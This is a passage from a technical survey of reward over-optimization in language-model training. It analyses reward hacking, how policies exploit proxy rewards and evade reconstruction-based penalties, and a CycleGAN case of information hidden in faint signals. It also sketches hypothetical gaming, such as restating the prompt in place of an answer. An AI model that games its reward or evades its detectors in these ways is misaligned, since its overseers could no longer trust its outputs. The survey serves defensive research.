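Gao and colleagues also explain why reinforcement learning can search further from the original policy than best-of-N can. Best-of-N always samples from the original policy, while each reinforcement learning update starts from the policy that the previous update produced. A response too rare to appear in the first round can therefore become likely after several smaller changes, if each change raises the reward.

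### The rise and fall of true reward

To measure over-optimization without hiring annotators for every test, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, on which they trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the gold score followed

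$$R_{\mathrm{BoN}} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to $N = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, and then tested it successfully up to $N = 60{,}000$, or about 10. The Gaussian example has the same shape as the best-of-N curve, because its average true reward is $\sqrt{2}\,d - 0.2d^2$ minus a constant.

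"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall in gold score mainly to responses that leave the proxy's training distribution, where features such as length no longer indicate quality. This supports penalizing unfamiliar responses. But the paper's KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence and only had the same effect as stopping training earlier, though the paper cautions that this result may depend on its settings. To do better, a reconstruction penalty would have to direct the policy away from bad responses, not just slow its optimization.

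The amount of preference data also limits how much optimization is useful. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. For a policy with divergence at most $K$ that learns from $M$ comparisons, they prove

$$\text{true gain} \;\leq\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

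where $p$ is the probability that a given response is a possible answer to a given prompt. The limit from $K$ comes from how far the policy can move, and the limit from $M$ comes from how many relevant responses the comparisons cover.

If $M = 300{,}000$ and $p = 0.001$, the second term is 6.4, so divergence beyond 6.4 nats can't raise the bound on the true gain. Doubling that threshold would take about 600 times as many comparisons. In the model, comparisons provide no information about responses outside the data set, whereas a real reward model can generalize. Even so, the predicted scaling fitted the results closely ($R^2$ between 0.97 and 0.99) when Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on labels from a 70-billion-parameter model.

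### Information hidden in generated maps

CycleGAN, a method for translating images from one style to another, shows how training can satisfy a reconstruction loss without doing what its designers wanted. One network, $F$, turns aerial photographs into maps, and another, $G$, turns maps back into photographs. Two further networks judge whether the generated images look real. To make the map preserve the content of the photograph, training also minimizes a reconstruction loss

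$$\|G(F(x)) - x\| + \|F(G(y)) - y\|$$

where $x$ is a photograph and $y$ a map. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained the system on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. On new photographs, the reconstruction was nearly identical to the original, even where the map lacked the necessary detail. In one case, $G$ restored a pattern of black dots on a white roof from an area of the map that looked solid grey.

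$F$ had encoded the missing detail in variations in the map too faint to see. Adding noise with a standard deviation of about three brightness levels out of 256 changed the reconstruction almost as much as any amount of noise could, and ordinary JPEG compression destroyed the reconstruction. Many different photographs correspond to the same map, so a map without this hidden detail could not have achieved such a low loss.

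Training the two networks together made this easier. Chu and colleagues compare the training to a continual attack on $G$ in which $G$ becomes more sensitive to faint signals, which helps the attack succeed. A fixed detector wouldn't change in this way. But when they held $G$ fixed and searched for maps that would make it produce a chosen photograph, faint changes to almost any map were enough. A low reconstruction error therefore shows that the information is present in some form, but not that a person could see it or that it carries the intended meaning.

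*Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (2019) suggests adding noise during training to destroy the hidden signal. This works because the signal is faint, but the noise would not remove a reward-hacked answer that is wrong in plain, fluent sentences.

### Penalizing unfamiliar actions in DOSER

Offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed set of recorded actions, offers a more direct test of a reconstruction penalty. A value network estimates the future reward of each action, and a policy learns to choose actions with high estimates. The estimates are unreliable for actions missing from the records, so the policy tends to choose actions whose reward the network overestimates.

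*Beyond Penalization* (May 2026) describes DOSER, a method that trains one diffusion model on the recorded actions in each situation and another on the situations themselves. An action or situation counts as unfamiliar if its denoising error exceeds a percentile threshold.

DOSER penalizes only some unfamiliar actions. A third network predicts the situation an action would lead to. If that situation is familiar and its estimated value is at least as high as that of the situation after the best familiar action, DOSER raises the action's target value. Otherwise, it pulls the value towards the lowest possible value.

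On nine data sets of simulated walking and running robots, DOSER averaged 93.2 points on a normalized scale, compared with 93.0 for the best earlier method. Its lead was larger on two tasks in which a robot hand turns a pen, where it scored 83.6 against 72.7, although its score on one of them varied widely between runs. A simpler version that penalized all unfamiliar actions equally averaged 91.6 on the nine robot data sets, so most of DOSER's performance doesn't depend on treating those actions more selectively.

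These results count in favour of reconstruction penalties, because the policy searched for high estimated value under the penalty and still performed well in the simulator, which measures the true reward. But the actions were short lists of motor commands, which leave much less room for exploitation than text does. The best threshold and penalty weight also differed between data sets, and narrow data needed a stricter threshold and a heavier penalty.

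The benchmark scores also don't measure how DOSER would handle actions optimized to pass its detector. DOSER doesn't penalize actions below the detector's threshold, so the policy can move freely among them. The performance guarantee assumes that the detector's probability of error is below some small $\varepsilon$ for every situation and action. If the detector reliably passes even one bad action, its probability of error for that action is close to 1, and the guarantee becomes useless. A low average error rate wouldn't help, because the policy could choose that action every time.

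### Attackers who know the detector

Tsai, Chao and colleagues (2023) tested this more directly in *Test-time Detection and Repair of Adversarial Samples via Masked Autoencoder*, where they tried to detect photographs that attackers had changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. A masked autoencoder receives only some patches of an image and predicts the rest, so it can't copy its input. With a threshold on its prediction error that flagged 20% of clean images, the method caught 82% of altered ones on average across eight attacks, but only 57% to 59% for two attacks that made especially subtle changes.

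Those attackers ignored the detector. In a second test, they knew about it and maximized

$$\text{classifier loss} - \lambda \times \text{reconstruction error}$$

A policy trained under a reconstruction penalty is in the position of an attacker who knows the detector, because the penalized reward has the same form as that attacker's objective. The penalty itself directs the policy towards outputs with low reconstruction error.

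As the attackers put more weight on reconstruction error, the classifier labelled more of their images correctly. Tsai and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to fool both networks at once. This suggests that a penalty can be useful even if it can be evaded, as long as evading it lowers the reward enough. However, they report the classifier's accuracy but not how many of the informed attacks passed the detector, so we don't know how many fooled both. The attackers were also limited to tiny changes to a real photograph, while a language model can write an entirely different response.

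### Training reward models on their own failures

Adversarial training is meant to correct the reward model directly. Bukharin and colleagues train a policy to find responses that one reward model scores very high and a second scores very low. They add about 1,000 of these to the training data, each paired with an ordinary response marked as better, and train the reward model again. In tests on three large reward models, human judges rated 79% to 100% of the policy's responses as worse than the ordinary ones.

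After two rounds, the search no longer found successful attacks on the retrained model. Policies trained against it kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against an ordinary reward model. The process took 672 hours of computation on A100 processors, compared with 224 for standard training. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the results worse, possibly because the examples were too similar. The method also can't find responses that all the reward models overrate, so a policy could still exploit them.

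Protection against one type of attack may not extend to others. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tested whether repeated small edits could raise the scores of rejected responses above those of preferred ones. Training on a combination of attacks reduced the success rate of simple character and word edits from 93.3% to 62.7%. The success rate of replacing words with plausible alternatives fell only from 99.3% to 97.0%, although this attack needed more edits than before. No method gave complete protection against any attack.

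Partial protection still helped in reinforcement learning. Policies trained with the hardened reward model stayed closer to the reference policy, and another language model judged their answers better in 46.3% of comparisons and worse in 42.6%, a small but statistically significant difference. An attacker who makes hundreds of targeted edits is a harsher test than ordinary training, where the policy has to find exploits through its own samples.

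In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) keep the reward model fixed and train a separate auditor to recognize exploitative responses from the reward model's internal representations. One policy searches for exploits while the auditor learns to detect them. The auditor then lowers the rewards of suspicious responses during the main training. An auditor trained on one kind of task also helped suppress exploits on others. Unlike a detector trained only on normal data, the auditor is trained on examples of what it should reject.

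*HARVE* uses such examples to change the reward. Many reward models compute their score as a weighted sum of the last hidden state, like $w \cdot h$ in the linear example. HARVE compares good and hacked responses to find directions in the hidden states associated with hacking, then removes the part of $w$ that points along them. Movement in those directions then earns no reward, so it doesn't need a penalty. Taken together, the tested reward models became more robust without retraining, but a hack along a direction that the examples don't reveal would still be rewarded.

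## Regularizing reward-model training by reconstructing the prompt

Developers can also apply a penalty earlier, while the reward model is still learning from preference pairs. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes CARP, a method that penalizes responses that reveal little about the prompt. For example, "What a wonderful question!" could open an answer to any prompt, while an explanation of the tides fits only a few. Lu and colleagues use the term "artifacts" for features that don't depend on the prompt, such as padding and flattery. The prompt should be harder to reconstruct from a response full of artifacts, so the reconstruction error can serve as a penalty.

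### Predicting the prompt from the response

An existing language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, first converts the response into hidden states. A sparse autoencoder turns these into a long list of features $u$, keeps the 192 strongest and sets the rest to zero. Sparse autoencoders are meant to give each feature a recognizable meaning, which the individual numbers in a hidden state usually lack. A linear decoder with weights $L$ and $b$ then predicts the prompt's embedding $h_c$, the hidden state that the same language model computes at the prompt's last token. The squared error is the Semantic Alignment Score, or SAS:

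$$s(c,y) = \|Lu + b - h_c\|^2$$

A lower score means better alignment. Lu and colleagues call the score a reconstruction error, but it is a prediction error because the decoder works from the response's features, not from the prompt.

They trained the decoder on 20,000 prompts with four responses each, one from an existing data set and three from different large language models. The four responses share a subject but differ in length and tone. Features of length and tone are therefore of little use for identifying a response's prompt, and the decoder should learn to give them little weight. In one example, an answer to whether tacos are a Mexican dish scored 0.7713, and a more gushing version with the same facts scored 0.7767.

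### From the score to the reward

CARP computes the score for both responses in each preference pair and adds the difference to the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(c,y_w)-r(c,y_l) + k\,[\,s(c,y_w)-s(c,y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

Here $k$ sets the weight of the score. If the preferred response has the lower score, the added term is negative, and the reward network must give that response a larger lead to reach the same loss. Suppose the preferred response leads by one point. In ordinary training, the pair's gradient has a weight of $1-\sigma(1) = 0.27$. The weight rises to 0.73 if the score agrees with the annotator and the added term is −2, and falls to 0.05 if the score disagrees and the term is +2.

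To find the reward that this loss favours, define $r' = r + ks$. The loss then depends only on $r'(c,y_w) - r'(c,y_l)$, so it is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss for $r'$. If $r_0$ minimizes the ordinary loss, then $r' = r_0$ at the minimum, and

$$r(c,y) = r_0(c,y) - k\,s(c,y)$$

This is the penalized reward $r - \lambda a$ again, with the alignment score as the abnormality score.

The derivation assumes that the reward network can represent any function and that training finds the best one. Even then, the loss constrains the reward only on the responses in the preference data. A penalty applied at selection time is computed afresh for every response, but CARP scores new responses with the reward network alone, which has to approximate the penalty from its effect on the training loss. If a policy produces a new kind of padding, the decoder might give it a high score, but the reward network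 may not have learned to lower the reward. The approximation also has an advantage, because a text that exploits a quirk in the decoder's features gains nothing unless the reward network has learned the same quirk.

### Assumptions that a policy could break

Lu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the decoder's prediction depends mainly on the intent behind the prompt and hardly at all on artifacts. They assume that the response's embedding is a sum, $f(w) + g(z)$, where $w$ is the intent and $z$ is the artifact, and that the artifact is independent of the prompt and its intent. They also assume that $g(z)$ averages zero and is sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are no more common than under a Gaussian with some standard deviation $\sigma$.

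Another assumption concerns the sparse features. The features that the intent alone would place among the 192 strongest have to exceed all others by some gap $\delta$, or an artifact could displace them. With $m$ features in total, the proof bounds the probability of a displacement by

$$2m\exp\!\left(-\frac{\delta^2}{8\sigma^2}\right)$$

For 100,000 features, this is below 1 only if $\delta$ is at least 9.9 times $\sigma$. The bound on the prediction for a new response also includes a term that grows with $\sigma\sqrt{m}$ and does not shrink with more training data. The guarantee is therefore informative only when artifacts are very small.

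A single-feature example shows what a larger artifact can do. Let the prompt's embedding be the intent $w$, with variance 1, and let the feature be $w + z$, where $z$ has variance 0.25. The best linear decoder multiplies the feature by $1/1.25 = 0.8$. The table gives the scores of three responses to a prompt with $w = 2$.

| Artifact $z$ | Feature | Predicted embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
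| 0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0 |

The response that exaggerates the intent gets a lower, and so better, score than the one with no artifact. If artifacts were independent of the prompt, this advantage would even out across prompts, because an artifact of 0.5 raises the score to 0.64 on a prompt with $w = -2$. But a policy conditions on the prompt, so it can produce whichever artifact lowers the score. Independence is therefore probably the easiest assumption for a trained policy to break.

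The assumptions about the average and the extremes apply to the responses used to train the decoder, but optimization can change both the average and the extremes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model, trained without CARP, that accidentally learned to overrate apologies. As the policy kept exploiting this, an artifact that had varied from response to response became systematic, and training eventually collapsed.

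Even without optimization, it is unclear how the additive model could represent correctness. Responses to the same prompt share the same $w$, so a right and a wrong answer can differ only in $z$. If $z$ is independent of the prompt, these differences must follow the same distribution for every prompt. But they actually depend on the prompt, since a wrong answer about a capital city contains the wrong city and a wrong answer to a sum contains the wrong number.

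### Stylistic rewrites and human preferences

Lu and colleagues tested the decoder on 300 preferred responses to requests for help, mathematics problems and safety-related prompts. A language model rewrote half of them to be longer and half to be more sycophantic, without changing the facts. The decoder gave the original the lower score in 87.7% of the pairs. This fell to 79.3% when the decoder was trained without the three extra responses per prompt, and to 83.3% when it was trained on 80,000 prompts with one response each. Varied responses to the same prompt therefore helped more than additional prompts, but the difference is only 13 pairs, and each figure comes from the decoder's best training epoch on this same test. Accuracy was 74.7% when the decoder used ordinary embeddings instead of sparse features.

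The decoder gave the preferred response the lower score in 48.7% of the pairs, about as often as guessing would. Lu and colleagues take this as evidence that the score adds information that human labels don't contain. It also means that the score is almost no help in identifying the better of two ordinary answers to the same question. This weakens another part of their argument, which assumes that preferred responses usually capture the prompt's intent better. In the data they used to train reward models, preferred responses had only slightly lower scores.

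### Results for the reward model

Lu and colleagues trained reward models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on 70,000 preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which the better response is known. The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly. RRM is an earlier method that adds training examples designed to break the link between artifacts and human labels.

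| Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, ordinary | 97.77 | 54.82 | 83.24 | 66.18 | 72.46 |
| 2B, RRM | 96.37 | 57.24 | 68.92 | 79.52 | 75.51 |
| 2B, CARP | 96.93 | 58.99 | 79.05 | 71.56 | 74.54 |
| 9B, ordinary | 96.37 | 63.37 | 89.73 | 82.88 | 83.22 |
| 9B, RRM | 97.21 | 67.98 | 80.95 | 91.40 | 85.93 |
| 9B, CARP | 94.69 | 68.86 | 88.24 | 89.87 | 86.83 |

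CARP improved the overall result for both sizes, but RRM did better with the smaller model. Lu and colleagues used RewardBench to choose $k$, so the reported gains are probably somewhat too high. The 9B model improved most on reasoning, although the score itself ranked the preferred response higher in only 47% of the mathematics pairs. The improvement therefore probably came indirectly, for example because the reward model relied less on length or style.

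A test with rewritten responses supports this explanation. Lu and colleagues lengthened helpful responses and then shortened them without changing their content. A reward model with no length preference would choose each version half the time. The ordinary 9B model scored 24.6%, which indicates a strong preference, while the CARP model scored 48.0%. In another comparison, both versions were long but one drifted slightly off topic. The ordinary model preferred the on-topic version in 50.0% of cases and the CARP model in 64.2%, so the CARP model still chose the drifting version about a third of the time.

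The only test that involved optimization was best-of-8. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares responses with those of GPT-4, both reward models selected responses that won 40.99% of comparisons. CARP's selections were shorter, averaging 1,611 characters against 1,667, and their length-corrected win rate was higher, at 49.94% against 48.31%. Best-of-8 moves at most about 1.2 nats of KL divergence from the original policy. Lu and colleagues did not train a policy against the reward model, so their results don't show whether the improvement would survive reinforcement learning.

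### Refusals and the size of the penalty

CARP lowered accuracy on safety for both model sizes. Lu and colleagues explain that the right answer to a harmful request is often a refusal, which can look off-topic, while a dangerous answer follows the prompt closely. So they switch off the penalty for pairs where the preferred response scores higher than the rejected one by more than a threshold $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.005$, this affects about 7% of the training pairs.

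Accuracy depends heavily on the threshold. With $\tau = 1$, which almost never switches the penalty off, the 2B model's accuracy on safety fell to 65.68% and its overall accuracy to 66.83%, well below the ordinary model's 72.46%. The derivation of $r = r_0 - ks$ applies only when the penalty is always on, so the version closest to the theory did worse than having no penalty. With $\tau = 0$, the penalty acts only when it agrees with the annotator, and overall accuracy was 73.94%, so most of the gain didn't require going against the annotator's choice.

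The published settings also suggest that the reward network never fully learned the penalty. For the 9B model, $k$ was 64,000, so a difference of 0.005 in alignment score changes the required lead by 320 points. A lead of two points corresponds to a preference probability of 0.88. A network that had fully learned this penalty would rank responses almost entirely by their alignment scores, and would be close to chance in accuracy. The model instead ranked 86.83% of pairs correctly. It trained for only two epochs, with the penalty active in the second.

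If the scores enter the loss at their published scale, the penalty probably works more like a filter on the training data. A score difference of 0.001 between the two responses in a pair changes the required lead by 64 points, so the pair's gradient gets almost full weight if the score agrees with the annotator and almost none if it disagrees. This would explain the poor safety result with $\tau = 1$, because training would largely ignore pairs where annotators preferred a refusal that looked off-topic. Lu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

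### Falsehoods and restated questions

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a response can be on topic and score well but still be false. They rely mainly on the human labels for factual accuracy and suggest combining the method with retrieval of outside information. This gap is serious when a policy is being optimized. A fluent wrong answer to a medical question contains the same medical terms as a correct one, so the decoder is unlikely to distinguish them, and the score probably misses the error.

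A response that restates the prompt could do better still. Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. The response names both medicines, explains why the question matters and lists the user's possible worries, but never answers. It contains most of what the decoder needs to predict the prompt, perhaps more than a short, correct "no" does. It corresponds to the artifact that exaggerates the intent in the one-feature example. If its ordinary reward is $D$ lower than the correct answer's and its alignment score is $\Delta s$ lower, the restatement wins whenever $k\,\Delta s > D$.

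Lu and colleagues did not test this inference, and there are reasons to doubt it. The decoder learned from real answers, so a response that only repeats a question may have unfamiliar features and a high score. Annotators would also reject most such responses, and if the preference data contains enough of them, $D$ will be large. A simple test would replace the responses in the 300 test pairs with paraphrases of their prompts and compare the scores. The existing rewrites don't resolve this question, because they add length and flattery to a response that still answers the prompt.

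### Reconstruction as an auxiliary loss

Reconstruction can also shape a reward model without penalizing individual responses. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes CausalRM, which splits the reward model's hidden state into a "causal" part, which alone determines the reward, and a "non-causal" part. A decoder has to reconstruct the hidden state from both parts, so that neither becomes empty. Another network learns to predict human preferences from the non-causal part, and training changes that part to make those predictions fail.

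CausalRM uses reconstruction error only as a training loss, so a policy can't raise its reward by making a response easier to reconstruct. But artifacts may still end up in the causal part of the representation. If annotators tend to prefer long answers, length helps to predict their choices, and training pushes it out of the non-causal part. The reconstruction loss then favours keeping it in the causal part, where it can affect the reward. Another loss limits how much information the causal part holds, but this only partly counteracts the effect, because length still helps to predict the labels. Unlike CARP, CausalRM was tested with policies trained by PPO, on mathematics and dialogue. The CausalRM paper reports better results than with earlier reward models and less sensitivity to length and sycophancy.

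### Keeping the ability to generate text

GRM, short for Generalizable Reward Model, regularizes the hidden states without reconstructing anything. Developers usually build a reward model by replacing a language model's output layer with a new layer that produces a single number. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, argue that the new layer's random starting weights can distort what the language model has learned. GRM therefore keeps the old output layer next to the new one and trains both on the same hidden states:

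$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{total}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reward}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{text}}$$

In the version of GRM that worked most reliably, the text loss trains the model to give the preferred response a high probability. Dai and colleagues' behaviour-supported method trains a reward model in a similar way, but then uses the token probabilities to restrict the policy, whereas GRM uses only the reward.

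The motivation for GRM is a contest between the reward model and an adversarial policy:

$$\min_\theta\Big\{\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reward}}(\theta) + \gamma\max_\pi\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_\theta] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)\Big\}$$

Minimizing this term would lower the reward available to the policy that best exploits the model. The inner problem of finding that policy has an exact solution in which the reward determines the policy, and substituting it produces text-generation losses under some further assumptions. But GRM's text layer has its own weights, so it no longer represents the policy that would exploit the reward. The derivation therefore explains where the losses come from but doesn't guarantee that the trained model resists an adversary.

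In the original experiments, GRM helped most on unfamiliar data and with few training examples. With 400,000 preference pairs, it raised a 2B model's accuracy from 72.1% to 73.2% on data similar to the training set and from 73.4% to 79.8% on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. With 40,000 pairs, it raised a 7B model's RewardBench average from 68.2% to 78.3%.

Yang and colleagues also optimized against reward models trained on 20,000 pairs, and scored the results with a gold reward model trained on all of the much larger data set those pairs came from. In best-of-N with up to 405 samples, the gold score rose by about 1.5 with the 7B GRM, compared with 0.5 with an ordinary reward model. During one epoch of PPO, the gold scores of the other methods soon began to fall, while GRM's kept rising along with the proxy reward.

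Later tests were less favourable. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran PPO with the same policy and gold model, again on prompts similar to the reward model's training data. GRM's gold score rose quickly, then declined. On prompts from a different distribution, the 2B version's gold score improved under PPO but fell in best-of-N as the number of samples grew. The 7B version showed no clear sign of reward hacking on these prompts.

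The benefit also depends on the underlying language model. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) added GRM's text loss to two Llama reward models. The average RewardBench score rose from 74.1% to 77.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model but fell from 72.8% to 71.2% for the 3-billion-parameter model. Both groups were promoting their own methods and may have tuned GRM less carefully than its developers did. Zhang and colleagues found that GRM's training was unstable and sensitive to $\alpha$, which could explain some of the disagreement.

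## Lowering rewards for responses with unusual hidden states

CARP builds its score into the reward model during training. Two other methods use the reward model's hidden state for each response to compute a penalty for that response. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) applies its penalty, called caution, when choosing among sampled responses. The other method applies its penalty during reinforcement learning, using a reward model called InfoRM.

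### Predicting the reward model's hidden state

Caution compares the outputs of two networks. The target network consists of the first ten layers of the reward model, with fixed weights. It turns a prompt $c$ and a response $y$ into a hidden state $T(c,y)$. The predictor $P$ is a separate network that receives the same text and learns to output the same hidden state. It trains on responses that a language model wrote to ordinary prompts, so it needs no human labels. Caution then subtracts the squared prediction error from the proxy reward:

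$$r_{\mathrm{pen}}(c,y) = r(c,y) - \lambda\,\|P(c,y) - T(c,y)\|^2$$

The predictor receives the text but not the hidden state, so it can't copy the hidden state as an autoencoder with a large code could. But the reward model computes the hidden state from that same text, so a predictor with the same architecture could in principle match it on every input.

The idea comes from random network distillation, which Yuri Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018 to encourage agents to explore in games that rarely award points. The agent gets a bonus equal to a predictor's error in matching a fixed network with random weights. The error is large in situations the agent has rarely visited, and the bonus fades as the predictor learns from repeated visits. Caution subtracts the error instead of adding it, replaces the random network with part of the reward model, and trains the predictor once, in advance.

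### Choosing among 512 answers

Yu and colleagues tested caution with best-of-N. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 wrote up to 512 answers to each problem, and an open reward model called OASST scored them. The true reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so the results don't depend on another model's judgement. The predictor learned only from answers to training problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The other two tests were MATH-500, which has harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard, which has difficult reasoning tasks outside mathematics.

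The table shows the percentage of problems for which the chosen answer was correct, at each method's best $N$ and at $N = 512$.

| Selection by | GSM8K, best | GSM8K, 512 | MATH-500, best | MATH-500, 512 | BigBench-Hard, best | BigBench-Hard, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

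On GSM8K, caution raised the final accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1%. Sampling fewer responses would also give some of this gain, since the reward model alone reached 79.3% at its best $N$, though finding that $N$ requires problems with known answers. Yu and colleagues say that caution's accuracy rises with every increase in $N$, but their figures show that it falls 1.5 points from its peak to $N = 512$.

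The penalty strongly influences these choices. Yu and colleagues put both scores on the same scale and tested weights from 0, which uses only the reward model, to 1, which uses only the penalty. The weight therefore seems to be the penalty's share of the total, not the $\lambda$ in the formula. The best weight was 0.8, at which the penalty counts four times as much as the reward. Final accuracy was 72.5% at 0.2, 76.0% at 0.4 and 81.0% at 0.8.

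The choice of target also affects accuracy. With a random network as the target and the same weight of 0.8, final accuracy was 74.9%, versus 71.2% for the reward model alone in the same test. Random targets reduced the decline at large $N$ but lowered the best accuracy from 78.9% to 78.1%. The reward model's own features seem to provide most of the benefit. In a smaller test with 100 problems, final accuracy rose from 77% with a two-layer target to 84% with a ten-layer target.

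### When the penalty does better without the reward model

On BigBench-Hard, the penalty alone reached 22.1%, and adding the reward model halved this to 11.0%. The penalty alone selects the answer whose hidden state is easiest to predict, without estimating the answer's quality.

The penalty works only if typical answers are correct more often than unusual ones, and here they apparently were. With $N = 1$ there is nothing to select, so all three methods have the same accuracy, which can't be much above the reward model's best of 17.3%. The penalty alone did better than that. The reward model's accuracy fell to 1.7% at $N = 512$, so it must have given much higher scores to answers with some feature of wrong answers. Any rule that didn't depend on this feature would have avoided the collapse, so part of the penalty's advantage comes from how bad the reward model was.

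Answer format may explain much of the rest. The GSM8K prompt asks for the final number after a special marker. Yu and colleagues explain that, on easier problems, most responses contain the right number but some lack the required format, and the penalty filters these out. In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer without the marker first out of 1,000, and adding the penalty moved it to 996th. A simple rule that discards answers without the marker might achieve much of the same gain, but they don't list one among their baselines. A more informative test would compare prediction errors for right and wrong answers that all follow the format.

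Favoring typical responses can also be harmful when a language model usually makes the same mistake on a problem. The most typical answer then contains that mistake, and a larger $N$ makes the penalty more likely to select it.

### Better predictors and worse choices

One experiment by Yu and colleagues is directly relevant to whether prediction error has the same weakness as reconstruction error. They compared predictors that copied the reward model's architecture with simpler ones of the same depth and width. They also varied how each predictor converts words into numbers (its embeddings) and whether it has an extra output layer (the projection).

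| Predictor | Training loss | Best accuracy | Accuracy at 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, shared embeddings, trainable | 0.127 | 80.3% | 80.2% |
| Full, shared embeddings, frozen | 0.127 | 80.4% | 78.4% |
| Simplified, shared embeddings, trainable | 0.242 | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Simplified, shared embeddings, frozen | 0.246 | 81.5% | 81.3% |
| Simplified, separate embeddings | 0.255 | 82.7% | 81.8% |
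| Simplified, no projection | 0.281 | 81.8% | 81.3% |

The full predictors matched the hidden states about twice as closely but led to worse choices. Yu and colleagues explain that these predictors also reproduced the hidden states of unfamiliar responses too well. This would correspond to an autoencoder whose learned range extends far beyond its training data.

The experiments measured the accuracy of the chosen answers, not how well each predictor recognized unfamiliar ones, so the explanation remains a plausible inference. A lower loss also does not always hurt, since the simplified predictor with the lowest loss had the highest final accuracy of the four. The difference is mainly between the two architectures, perhaps because a copy of the target's architecture can learn the target's function more easily, including on text it has never processed.

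A developer can't use the training loss to choose a predictor, because a lower loss may mean either a better model of ordinary responses or a weaker penalty on unusual ones. The only way to tell which is to test the predictor on known bad responses.

### A guarantee for linear rewards

Yu and colleagues prove that caution improves on plain best-of-N in a simplified setting. Each response is a vector $y$ with $d$ components, drawn from a Gaussian centred on zero. The true reward is linear and depends only on the part of $y$ inside a subspace $V$ with far fewer than $d$ dimensions. The learned reward is also linear and equals the true reward inside $V$, but it may be wrong in any way outside $V$. The predictor starts with random weights and learns to match another random network, using only responses in $V$.

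Training on $V$ leaves the predictor's weights for directions outside $V$ at their random starting values. These differ from the target's weights, so the predictor's error is roughly proportional to the distance from $V$. The theorem uses this error, unsquared, as the penalty. If the predictor is wide enough and $\lambda$ is large enough, moving outside $V$ raises the penalty by more than it can raise the learned reward. As $N$ grows, the chosen response then falls short of the best available one by a fraction that shrinks toward zero, whereas with plain best-of-N that fraction stays fixed.

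Suppose the true reward is $a$ and the learned reward is $a + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent with distribution $N(0,1)$. The highest true reward among 512 responses averages 3.04. Plain best-of-N chooses a response with an average true reward of only $3.04/\sqrt{2} = 2.15$, because half the variance in the learned reward is error. Subtracting $|b|$ from the learned reward gives a score of exactly $a$ for the half of responses with positive $b$ and less than $a$ for the rest, so the chosen response has an average true reward of at least 2.8.

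In this setting, plain best-of-N still improves with every increase in $N$, but more slowly than it could, so the theorem doesn't explain the falling accuracy in the experiments. The theorem also assumes that the learned reward is exactly right inside $V$. This assumption excludes mistakes that look familiar, which caused the entire problem in the earlier example of free movement along a subspace.

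In the theorem, the predictor's training data lie in $V$, while the candidates also extend outside it. In the experiments, the same language model wrote both the training data and the candidates. A linear predictor trained on the full Gaussian would learn the target in every direction and have zero error everywhere. In practice, caution must therefore rely on unusual responses being rare in the training data and on the predictor's limited ability to fit them.

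The proof also requires the parts of $y$ inside and outside $V$ to be uncorrelated, a condition missing from the theorem's statement. If the best answers also tend to be the most unusual, the penalty lowers their rewards, and the guarantee no longer follows.

Every candidate in the experiments came from the base model, which was not trained against the penalty. Best-of-N searches for a high penalized reward, but only among 512 answers that the model was already likely to write. Yu and colleagues suggest that caution could produce cautious policies more generally, but they did not train one.

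### A reward model with a bottleneck

InfoRM's penalty has had that test. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, first changed the reward model itself. Their encoder turns a prompt and response into a Gaussian distribution $q(z \mid c,y)$ over a code $z$ with 128 or 256 numbers, and a small network $g$ computes the reward from the code. Training minimizes

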